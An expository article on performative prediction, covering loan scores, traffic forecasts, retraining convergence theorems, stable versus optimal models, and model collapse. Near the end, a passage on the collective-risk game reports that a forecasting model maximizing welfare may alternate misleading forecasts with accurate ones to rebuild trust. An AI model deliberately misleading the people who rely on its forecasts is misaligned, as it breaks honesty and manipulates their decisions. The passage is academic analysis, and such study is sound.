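# When an AI's predictions change the world they are trained to predict

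## Predictions that people act on

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts, because people act on it. The standard example is credit scoring. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose model puts a loan applicant at high risk of default. The bank then charges a high interest rate, which raises the repayments and makes the applicant more likely to default. People's responses can also make a prediction wrong. When a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a side road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

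The loan score is a self-fulfilling prediction because making it raises the chance of the predicted outcome. The traffic forecast is self-defeating (many authors write "self-negating") because making it lowers that chance. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the direction and strength of this effect with one number, the feedback coefficient b, which Hardt writes as β. It is how much the average outcome changes when the prediction rises by one unit, so it is positive for the loan score and negative for the traffic forecast. Hardt's examples include election polls, epidemiological forecasts, chatbots and AI assistants. An AI adviser is a deployed model whose forecasts or recommendations people or their software agents use to make decisions, and its feedback coefficient can be positive or negative.

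The sign of b does not determine whether the effect is welcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates this with two hospital models. The first estimates a discharged patient's risk of being readmitted soon. A high score triggers follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the forecast turns out wrong. The second estimates the risk of death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast turns out right.

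### Where the idea came from

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting defeats itself. In *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman (2014) quotes, in translation, his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess, and saw no end to the guessing.

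The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself true, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It opens with a parable about a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, have no influence on its orbit. Merton was troubled that the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) extends this worry to software, where a prediction that makes itself true produces no error signal to alert staff to the mistake behind it or lead the training procedure to correct it.

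In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's pessimism with a mathematical argument. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give its simplest form in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. When a forecaster publishes the prediction p, the outcome is R(p), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(p) = p. A forecaster who publishes the value of p at that point makes a prediction that comes true.

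A correct public forecast may not exist if the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose drivers flood a road whenever the forecast congestion is below one half and desert it otherwise. Forecasts below one half are then too low and all others are too high, so no single published number is correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a related difficulty in a model of market exchange. Unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

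Statistics and machine learning mostly developed without accounting for the effect of predictions on outcomes. Some researchers had studied special cases, such as applicants who adjust their details to get a better result from a classifier, but the general theory of learning assumed that the source of the data was fixed. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues changed that assumption and kept nearly all the rest of the theory.

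### The definitions

A model's *loss* on a case measures how badly it does there. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on case z, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. With squared loss, a borrower who defaults counts as 1, one who repays counts as 0, and the loss is the squared gap between that number and the score. The *risk* of a model is its average loss over cases from some source D:

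Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Ordinary risk minimization picks the model parameters θ with the lowest risk on fixed data D, usually past records, and relies on future cases coming from the same source.

*Calibration* is a different check for probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns 20%, the outcome happens 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value. This is easy to satisfy, since a forecaster who assigns everyone the population average passes. Once people act on predictions, it also matters which records the check uses. A credit score can be calibrated on all past loans and still be miscalibrated on the loans that the bank makes using that score.

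Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source D with a *distribution map* D(θ), the rule that gives, for each deployed model θ, the data the world then produces. An invented bank makes this concrete. Its applicants are all alike, and at the ordinary interest rate 10 in 100 default. Each percentage point on the score makes the loan dearer and adds 0.3 of a point to the default rate. So b is 0.3, and the map is

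default rate = 10% + 0.3 × score.

Ordinary risk minimization on the old records gives a score of 10%, which is perfectly calibrated on those records. When the bank uses this score, it charges borrowers more, and 13% of them default.

The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own induced data would leave it unchanged, because no rival does better on those data:

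Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every available model θ′.

It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all the models available:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every available model θ′.

The two conditions differ in one symbol on the right-hand side, which determines the data used to evaluate the rival model. For stability, this is the data that the deployed model produced, and for optimality, it is the data that the rival would have produced.

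*Repeated risk minimization* means repeatedly retraining a model to minimize loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous version. At the hypothetical bank, this moves the score from 10% to 13%, then to 13.9%, and then towards 14.3%, where the score matches the default rate.

| Score the bank deploys | Default rate that follows | Performative risk (squared loss) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
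| 10% | 13% | 0.114 | Best on the old records |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.122 | Performatively stable |
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 | Performatively optimal |

Retraining has raised this bank's squared loss from 0.114 to 0.122, even though each round reduced the loss on the data available at the time. The optimal score is 0%, which is miscalibrated because 10 in 100 borrowers still default. It gives the lowest loss because it keeps defaults rare, and squared loss is low when outcomes are easy to predict.

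Perdomo and colleagues show the same gap with a biased coin. A visible feature shows which side each toss favours. Without a forecast, that side's probability is 50% plus a margin μ, and a forecast adds b times its own margin above 50%. The stable forecast has a margin of μ/(1 − b) and the optimal one has μ/(1 − 2b), so they coincide only when b is zero. If μ and b are both 0.2, then on tosses that favour heads the stable model forecasts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83% and heads comes up 77% of the time. It has the lower loss despite overstating the chance of heads, because the overstatement makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing loss *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which fits the data as they currently are.

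### Worlds with and without memory

The notation D(θ) rests on two assumptions. The first is that the same model always induces the same data, regardless of when it is deployed or what happened before. The second is that only the deployed model changes the data, which rules out the effects of recessions, roadworks and competitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend this simplicity as a virtue, and it probably is one for a first analysis.

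The notation also doesn't represent how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic probably settles into a new pattern within hours of a change in route advice, whereas a lender may wait years for applicants to work out how a new scoring model treats them. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of an applicant who needs months to build the credit history that a new classifier rewards. A team that retrains during such a period is fitting its model to people who are still adjusting to the previous one.

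Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, put memory into the framework with a *transition map*. The new data d′ depend on the previous data d as well as on the model:

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

A model and its data are then a stable pair if the data do not change while the model stays deployed and the model has the lowest loss on those data.

Memory can affect the data in two different ways. In one of the examples from Brown and colleagues, a fixed share of the population adapts to the current model each period while the rest stay as they were. If the developer keeps the model fixed, the data gradually approach the same D(θ) that the memoryless framework would give. Another example divides the population into groups that learn of new models at different speeds, so the slowest are still responding to a model that the developer dropped several rounds ago. In both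 examples, it helps to keep the model fixed until the data settle and then retrain, which Brown and colleagues call delayed repeated risk minimization.

Memory can also amplify the response. Brown and colleagues give a case in which each period's outcome equals 1, plus a coefficient times the previous outcome, plus the same coefficient times the current prediction. With a coefficient of 0.6, retraining would settle at a prediction of 2.5 if there were no memory term. With the memory term, each new prediction is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one, so the predictions grow without limit. This happens once the coefficient reaches one half. A one-unit rise in the prediction adds 0.6 to the outcome at first, then another 0.36 as that outcome feeds into the next, and eventually a total of 1.5. A developer who measured the feedback after one period would find 0.6 and miss more than half of the total effect.

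More recently, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes less structure, allowing the data to depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. The drawback is that the data may never approach a limit, whatever sequence of models the developer deploys, so "the data this model produces" is no longer a well-defined target.

### Settling, accuracy and welfare

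Feedback in deployed models raises three questions that have separate answers, though people often treat them as one: whether retraining settles on a stable model, whether that model is accurate, and whether people are better off.

The invented bank's scores settle because each change is 0.3 times the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that models with well-behaved losses settle when the data respond weakly enough to the model. When the parameters stop moving, the developer learns only that the model and its data agree.

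Accuracy is harder to judge, partly because the word covers both calibration and low performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data a model helps produce give no reason to change it. A developer can easily check stability by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether any model beats the deployed one. This check doesn't measure how another model would perform on the data it would itself bring about. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find calibrated predictions however they influence a bounded outcome, even if the outcome jumps in response to small changes in the prediction. But he also proves that a predictor can pass every bounded calibration test on the data it induces and still have the highest performative risk of any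 model in the comparison. In an extreme case, an event's probability equals whatever forecast is published. Every forecast is then calibrated, but the expected squared loss is highest for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 100%.

*Welfare* means how well the affected people do, measured apart from the model's accuracy. For borrowers, defaults are a rough measure of it. At the invented bank, about 14 in 100 borrowers default under the stable score, compared with 10 at the ordinary rate. The performatively optimal score leads to fewer defaults than the stable one, but only because the starting rate is low. Suppose the same bank lends to a riskier group, in which 60 in 100 default at the ordinary rate, with the 0.3 unchanged. Retraining now settles at a score of about 86%, and 86 in 100 default. The score with the lowest performative risk is 100%, and under it 90 in 100 default. Squared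 loss favors that score because it makes defaults nearly certain, and it includes no penalty for the thirty extra defaults. A lender that wants to avoid them has to include them in the training objective or track them separately.

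## Working out where retraining will end

The invented bank's scores settled quickly because its applicants were all alike and responded weakly. A real model has many parameters, and some of the people it affects respond more than others, so its developer needs another way to work out whether retraining will settle, and on what.

In each round of repeated risk minimization, the developer treats the data from the deployed model θ(t) as fixed and finds the model with the lowest average loss on them:

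θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ(t))).

Deploying θ(t+1) starts the next round. Each new model therefore has two losses, one at the end of training and another after people have responded to it. A developer who records only the first will see a good fit every time, even if the loop never settles.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss and the population's response meet three conditions:

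- **Sensitivity ε.** If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they induce are at most εd apart. The measure for data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other.
- **Strong convexity γ.** As θ varies, the loss curves upward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It has one lowest point and no flat stretches.
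- **Smoothness β.** The slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model θ\*, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ:

‖θ(t+1) − θ\*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ(t) − θ\*‖.

The proof tracks the distance between two models as each is retrained once. Suppose they start a distance d apart. By sensitivity, their data differ by at most εd. By smoothness, switching from one dataset to the other changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd at any θ. The slope on the first dataset is zero where the loss is lowest, so the slope on the second dataset is at most βεd there. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the lowest point, so the lowest point on the second dataset is at most βεd/γ away. The retrained models are these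 two lowest points, so they are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the originals. If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one model is unchanged by retraining, and repeated retraining leads to it from any start.

For squared loss and a model that is a single number, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. At the bank, ε is 0.3. Convergence slows sharply near the threshold. If each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.9, cutting it to a tenth takes about 22 rounds, and with a factor of 0.99 it takes about 230. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, 230 rounds would take several years.

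### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the conditions can stop retraining from converging. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weak the feedback is. In their example, the prediction is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times the prediction, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the prediction. Retraining treats the outcome as fixed, so the loss is a straight line in the new prediction and is lowest at one end of the range. Zero is stable, but from any other start retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever. A loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can produce a similar oscillation.

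If the loss is well behaved but the outcome responds too strongly to the prediction, retraining can make the predictions diverge. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, no stable model exists when ε is exactly 1, and every retraining raises the prediction by 1. When ε is above 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves the prediction away from it in increasingly large steps.

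The response can also jump, as on the road in Section 1, which drivers fill whenever the forecast congestion is below one half and avoid otherwise. No finite ε covers this case, because a tiny change in the forecast near one half reverses the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use the same rule as a counterexample. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. That fills the road, so the next retraining gives 1 again. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each has the largest possible squared error.

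Jumps like this probably occur wherever staff act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and the graduation rate jumps at that level. How much this disrupts retraining depends on how the scores are spread. If they are spread evenly around the cutoff, a small change in the model moves only a few students across it, and the data as a whole shift gradually. The road example is extreme because everyone receives the same forecast.

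Retraining on all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest, can help. If the road's forecaster starts at 0 and retrains this way, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, closing in on one half. The same paper proves a general result of this kind. If a training method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the models it has deployed is performatively stable, however people respond. Stability here means that no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data that the random choice produces. But identical applicants can receive different scores, depending on which model is drawn.

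Farina and Perdomo's method needs fewer deployments. For convex losses, the number is roughly the model's parameter count times the logarithm of the required precision. That could be practical for a credit scorecard with ten parameters, but hardly for a neural network with millions. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

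Above 1, finding even one stable model can be very hard by any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared loss and a linear response. The hard cases have many parameters, each confined to a range. Without those limits, the problem with a linear response usually reduces to solving a set of linear equations.

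### Smaller steps, limited data and neural networks

Many systems update a model a little at a time. In *repeated gradient descent*, the developer takes one step down the slope of the current loss, deploys the result and collects new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this also converges, under a stricter limit on ε, though it typically takes more rounds than full retraining. Small steps can also succeed where full retraining fails. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives an example in which a retailer's model sets a price and demand falls as the price rises. The loss is linear in the price, so full retraining goes to one end of the allowed range and never settles. Gradient steps shrink as demand shrinks, so they settle, but at the price where demand reaches zero.

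The theorem also assumes unlimited data from each deployment. With a finite sample, retraining ends up in a small region around the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for this case halves the permitted ε and needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features, so it rarely applies to realistic datasets. The later work on random mixtures needs far less data.

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, because it has many dips and flat stretches. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) get around this by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions and not directly to its parameters. This helps because squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever the network. Retraining then converges to a neighbourhood of a stable model, and the neighbourhood is smaller the better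 the network can approximate the true averages. The result requires a stricter condition on the data, namely that no deployed model may produce kinds of cases that another rules out. The three researchers tested a small two-layer network on credit data at four strengths of feedback. Retraining settled, as predicted, at the two weakest, which are the only two that the theory covers.

### A simulated lender

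Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated lender. They took records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression to predict default from ten features. Applicants could alter three of these features, namely how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held. After each deployment, every applicant shifted each of the three in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, by ε times the weight the model gave it. Their default outcomes stayed the same, so the applicants were gaming the score without becoming safer borrowers.

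Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two features, which made the path easy to plot, the models swung back and forth for a large ε. Gradient steps showed the same pattern, more slowly.

The theorem's condition was stricter than convergence required. In this set-up γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tried, only 0.01 was low enough. None of the gradient runs met the corresponding condition, but those with small ε still converged. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, retraining that violates a condition only loses its guarantee, so a developer can't conclude from a failed condition that the loop will diverge. The simulation is weaker evidence about real lenders, because its designers chose how the applicants would respond and made the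 response exactly proportional to the model's weights.

### Reading the end point from two retrainings

The theorem tells a developer that retraining will settle, but not where. Hardt answers this for a simpler response. Suppose the average outcome for some kind of case is

average outcome = s + b × prediction,

where s is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the feedback coefficient. Retraining with squared loss sets the next prediction to the average outcome under the current one, so

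f(t+1) = s + b × f(t).

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. A good video holds people's attention whatever the platform predicts, but a high prediction also moves the video to a more prominent place, which raises its watch time. Suppose the average watch time is s + b × the prediction, where s is 10 minutes and b is 0.6. If the first prediction is 10 minutes, visitors watch for 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 minutes on average, and that becomes the next prediction. The one after is 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 19.6. The predictions approach s/(1 − b) = 25, and the remaining gap is multiplied by 0.6 each time, falling from 15 to 9 to 5.4.

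The platform doesn't need to know s or b beforehand. Two retrainings give three predictions, and each change is b times the previous one:

b = (19.6 − 16) / (16 − 10) = 0.6.

Then s = 16 − 0.6 × 10 = 10, and the end point is 10/0.4 = 25. Hardt suggests stopping after two retrainings and deploying the end point directly. If b differs between kinds of cases, the same calculation works for each kind separately.

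When b is negative, the predictions overshoot. With s at 10 and b at −0.6, they run 10, 4, 7.6, 5.44 and approach 10/1.6 = 6.25. The two-step estimate still recovers b, since (7.6 − 4)/(4 − 10) = −0.6. At b = −1 the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 without settling, and below −1 the swings grow.

When b is above 1, retraining runs away upwards. With b at 1.5, the predictions are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25. The formula still gives a stable point, but it is −20 minutes, which is meaningless for watch time. Hardt restores convergence with *regularization*, an addition to the loss that penalizes large predictions. If the penalty is δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

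f(t+1) = (s + b × f(t)) / (1 + δ),

which converges whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. So a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength.

| b | Penalty δ | First four predictions | Prediction at the end | Average outcome at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 10, 16, 19.6, 21.8 | 25 | 25 |
| −0.6 | none | 10, 4, 7.6, 5.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1.5 | none | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.3 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
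| 1.5 | 1 | 10, 12.5, 14.4, 15.8 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row, the penalized model settles on 20 minutes, but people who receive its recommendations watch for 40. In general, the penalty makes the model's predictions too small by a factor of 1 + δ. Such predictions may be acceptable for ranking videos, if b is the same for all of them, but not for telling a borrower the chance of default. Anagnostides and colleagues similarly warn that adding regularization to force convergence can remove the meaningful stable points of the original problem.

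### Amplification, collapse and the stable signal

Hardt argues that retraining, with suitable regularization or rescaling, converges to the direction of the stable signal even when the model's own influence is much larger. If clicks are 90% due to a platform's ranking and 10% due to the quality of the items, repeated optimization still ends up ranking the items by quality. Hardt contrasts these results with two common fears about feedback loops. One is that a loop amplifies whatever the model started with, which researchers have raised about predictive policing and recommendation. The other is that models trained on their own output get steadily worse until they collapse.

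The mathematics supports part of this. In the watch-time example, the end point is 25 whether the first prediction is 10 or 1,000, so an arbitrary starting error does die out. But the loop also amplifies the signal, from 10 minutes to 25, and would have amplified it to 100 if b were 0.9. Calling the signal "stable" means only that it doesn't depend on the model. If loan officers treat one group of borrowers more harshly whatever the score, that harshness is part of s, and retraining preserves it.

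The argument also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data and that outcomes are recorded accurately. A lender that stops lending to a group gets no new data on whether its members would repay. If police record crime mainly where a model sends patrols, the records partly reflect where the patrols went. Fears of runaway amplification are most plausible in settings like these, where the model's predictions determine which outcomes anyone observes, but Hardt's equations don't describe such settings. The final ranking may also differ from the ranking by s if b differs between cases.

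The same reasoning applies to language models that train on generated text. Suppose a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text. In Hardt's model, each round multiplies the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those of human text by λ. With 90% generated text, the gap falls to about a third of its initial size after ten rounds and to 1% after 44. The gap still approaches zero if the share of fresh text shrinks over time, provided the sum of that share over all rounds grows without limit. If the share halves each round, part of the initial gap remains for ever.

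Developers often keep old training data, which slows convergence. If each round adds 10% fresh and 90% generated text to a growing pool, Hardt's formula implies that halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds in total as have already been run.

Hardt assumes that each model reproduces the probabilities in its training text exactly, which implies that a model trained only on its own output never changes. Real training uses finite samples, which can miss rare words and facts that a later model trained only on generated text cannot recover. Research on model collapse studies this loss and is compatible with Hardt's result, since errors can build up without fresh data and a steady supply of it corrects them. Hardt's result depends on the fresh text being free of the models' influence, which is harder to ensure as more people write with AI help.

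### When the world drifts as well

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this by drawing a share α of the data from an outside source that changes over time and the rest from D(θ). The outside share weakens the feedback, so the permitted sensitivity ε is higher, and it doubles if at least half the data always come from outside. But the stable model now moves, and the retrained model is always one round behind it. The bound on the retrained model's total extra loss grows with how far the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works when the drift is mild and fails when it is fast and unpredictable.

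Drift does more damage to the two-step estimate. Suppose that s rises from 10 to 12 between the two retrainings in the watch-time example, perhaps because a holiday gives people more free time. The predictions are now 10, 16 and 21.6. The estimate of b is 5.6/6, or about 0.93, and the implied end point is 100 minutes. If s stays at 12, the true end point is 30 minutes. If s had risen by 2.4 instead of 2, the estimate of b would have been exactly 1, wrongly implying that no stable prediction exists.

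A third retraining reveals a one-off change like this, because the next ratio returns to 0.6, but it doesn't reveal a steady trend. If s keeps rising by 2 each round, successive estimates of b are 0.93, 0.96 and 0.97, which are close to one another but all far too high. Hardt acknowledges that the changes between successive predictions no longer identify b unless the developer knows something about how s and b vary. Comparing people who receive different predictions at the same time avoids the problem, since a trend that affects everyone equally cancels out.

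## Checking whether a stable model is a good one

After retraining settles on a stable model, the developer still has to find out how it compares with other models when each is tested on the data it would produce, and how the affected people fare. The 2020 theory partly answers the first question, but its answer can become useless at feedback strengths where retraining still converges.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

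Perdomo and colleagues prove that when feedback is weak, every stable model is close to every performatively optimal one. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. With ε and γ as before (the sensitivity of the data and the curvature of the loss),

distance between a stable model and an optimal model ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. If the developer deploys the optimal model instead, the data move by at most εd, which lowers that model's loss by at most Lεd. Its loss must then be no higher than the stable model's, so Lεd is at least γd²/2 and d can't exceed 2Lε/γ.

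For the invented bank, ε is 0.3, γ is 2, and L is 1, because changing one borrower from repaying to defaulting changes the squared loss by at most 1. The bound is therefore 0.3, or 30 percentage points. The actual distance between the stable score of 14.3% and the optimal score of 0% is about 14 points. Perdomo and colleagues also derive a limit on the extra loss, which is 0.69 for the bank. This limit is hardly informative, since the actual extra loss is 0.022 and squared loss can't exceed 1 here.

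The bound can fail to rule out anything at all. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The outcome is z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If γ and β are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at either end of the range and highest at 0. Retraining treats z as fixed, so it sets the next θ to the current outcome, which is 0.75 times the current θ. Repeated retraining therefore moves θ towards 0.

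| Round | Model θ | Loss at the end of training | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, training lowers the loss from −0.25 to −0.281, and deployment then raises it to −0.141. The same happens on a smaller scale in every later round. L is 1 in this example, so the bound is 1.5, which rules out none of the available models because they are all within 1 of the stable one. Allowing a wider range of θ doesn't help, because L grows with the range. If θ could go from −10 to 10, the stable model would still be 0 and the best achievable risk would be −25.

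Retraining converges in this example whenever ε is below γ/β, but if ε is also above half of γ/β, it converges to the worst model. With ε at 0.4, the performative risk would be 0.1θ² and the same stable model would be the best one. So a developer can't tell from convergence alone whether the model is good.

The loss in this example is unusual because it equals half the squared error minus half the squared outcome. The second term favours large outcomes, but training ignores it because it treats the outcome as fixed. Ordinary squared loss can lead to the same result, as in the construction behind Perdomo's theorem on calibrated forecasts with high risk. In that construction, an event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0%, retraining gives 1%, 2%, 3% and so on. Each refit improves the loss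 on the current data by 0.0001, yet by the time the forecast reaches 50%, the loss has risen from 0.01 to 0.25. The forecasts then alternate between 50% and 51%. The calibrated forecaster in the theorem picks at random between 50% and a value just above it, which is also where the loss is highest.

### True forecasts in the wrong order

Many systems use predictions mainly to rank items, and a stable model can rank them wrongly even if all its predictions come true. When b differs between items, Hardt's formula for the stable prediction, s/(1 − b), favours the items that respond most to being predicted.

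Suppose item A has an intrinsic score of 10 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while item B has a score of 8 and a coefficient of 0.6. The stable predictions are 10/0.8 = 12.5 for A and 8/0.4 = 20 for B. Both are accurate, since 10 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 12.5 and 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 20. If the platform starts by predicting the intrinsic scores, B overtakes A after one retraining, by 12.8 to 12. If both items had a coefficient of 0.4, A would stay ahead, with stable predictions of 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B.

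Whether this order is wrong depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the scores are minutes of watch time, people do watch B for 20 minutes once the platform promotes it, so the order is correct for a platform that only wants watch time but wrong for one that uses the ranking to measure quality. A penalty on large predictions can restore the order by intrinsic score because it reduces the model's influence, but here the penalty δ has to exceed 1.2. At δ = 2, the predictions are 3.6 for A and 3.3 for B, well below the actual outcomes of 10.7 and 10.

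### Accurate forecasts and falling welfare

The gap between accuracy and welfare can be larger when people's results depend on one another's choices. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) study this in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* using a collective-risk game, a simple model of problems such as containing a pandemic. Each member of a group has the same endowment and can pay a fraction c of it to help prevent a disaster. If at least a share T of the group pays, everyone is safe. Otherwise, everyone loses what they have with probability r. When c is less than r, a self-interested member pays only if the probability that their payment is the deciding one exceeds c/r.

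A model publishes a forecast of what each agent will do, and the other agents use it to judge whether their own payment would matter, though they don't have to believe it. After every round, each agent compares the forecast with its own expectations and updates its trust in the model by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has 50% trust in the model and thinks that each of two neighbours has an 80% chance of paying, while the model puts the chance at 10%. If neither pays, that result had a probability of 0.81 under the forecast and 0.04 under the agent's own belief, so the agent's trust rises to 0.81/0.85, or about 95%.

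To see the effect of retraining, take ten people who all belong to one group and fully trust the model. Let the endowment be 1, c be 0.2, r be 0.4 and T be one half, so five people have to pay. If the model forecasts exactly five payers, each of those five expects four others to pay, and so pays. The other five expect enough people to pay without them, so they keep their money. The forecast comes true, and the group keeps 9 of its 10 units.

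If the model forecasts seven payers, nobody's payment seems to matter, so nobody pays. Retraining then produces a forecast of no payers. A single payment can't reach the threshold, so again nobody pays. This forecast is also perfectly accurate, but the group keeps only 6 units on average. A first forecast of four payers leads to the same result one round later. The six people forecast not to pay do pay, so the next forecast is six payers, and then nobody pays.

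Of the eleven possible totals in the first forecast, only a total of five leads to success. If all totals are equally likely, the chance of success is 1 in 11, and in a group of a hundred it is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of random starting forecasts, the probability that retraining ends with no cooperation approaches 1 as the group grows. They describe this outcome as minimizing welfare, setting aside the small extra cost when some people pay in vain.

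The theorem assumes that people trust the model completely, calculate perfectly and all respond at once. Real groups would probably unravel less neatly. But the example doesn't depend on the model making errors, and a developer who monitored only accuracy would see a perfect score.

In that group, one accurate forecast is good for everyone, and retraining usually misses it. Sometimes no such forecast exists, much as in Braess's paradox, where a new road can slow every driver even though each takes the quickest route. Góis and colleagues show this with three people in a row. Each end person is in a group with only the middle person, and both must pay for that group to succeed. The middle person's group contains all three and needs two to pay. If both end people pay, the middle person's group succeeds without the middle person paying, so the middle person prefers not to pay and the other two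 groups fail. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody pays. To get all three to pay, the model has to understate the chance that one of the end people will. This makes people trust the model less, so for some settings the best policy for welfare alternates between misleading forecasts and accurate ones that rebuild trust.

The proposed mechanism trains a neural network to make forecasts that increase the number of successful groups. In simulations with 20 agents on a network with a few highly connected members, training for accuracy led to very low cooperation unless the threshold was about 30% or less. Training for welfare recovered much of the lost cooperation but made the forecasts less accurate, and training for both gave a range of compromises. At thresholds just below 100%, even training for welfare achieved little, probably because no forecast could make most groups succeed.

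Using the mechanism also requires knowing how agents make decisions and form trust. When the researchers left the effect of forecasts on trust out of the training, cooperation peaked at around 0.4, fell to about 0.1 and didn't recover. A developer working with real people would have to estimate that effect, so the simulations are stronger evidence that the problem exists than that a solution is ready.

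### When there are several stable models

The convergence theorem guarantees a single stable model only when ε is below γ/β. Otherwise, there may be several, and the starting model can determine which one retraining reaches.

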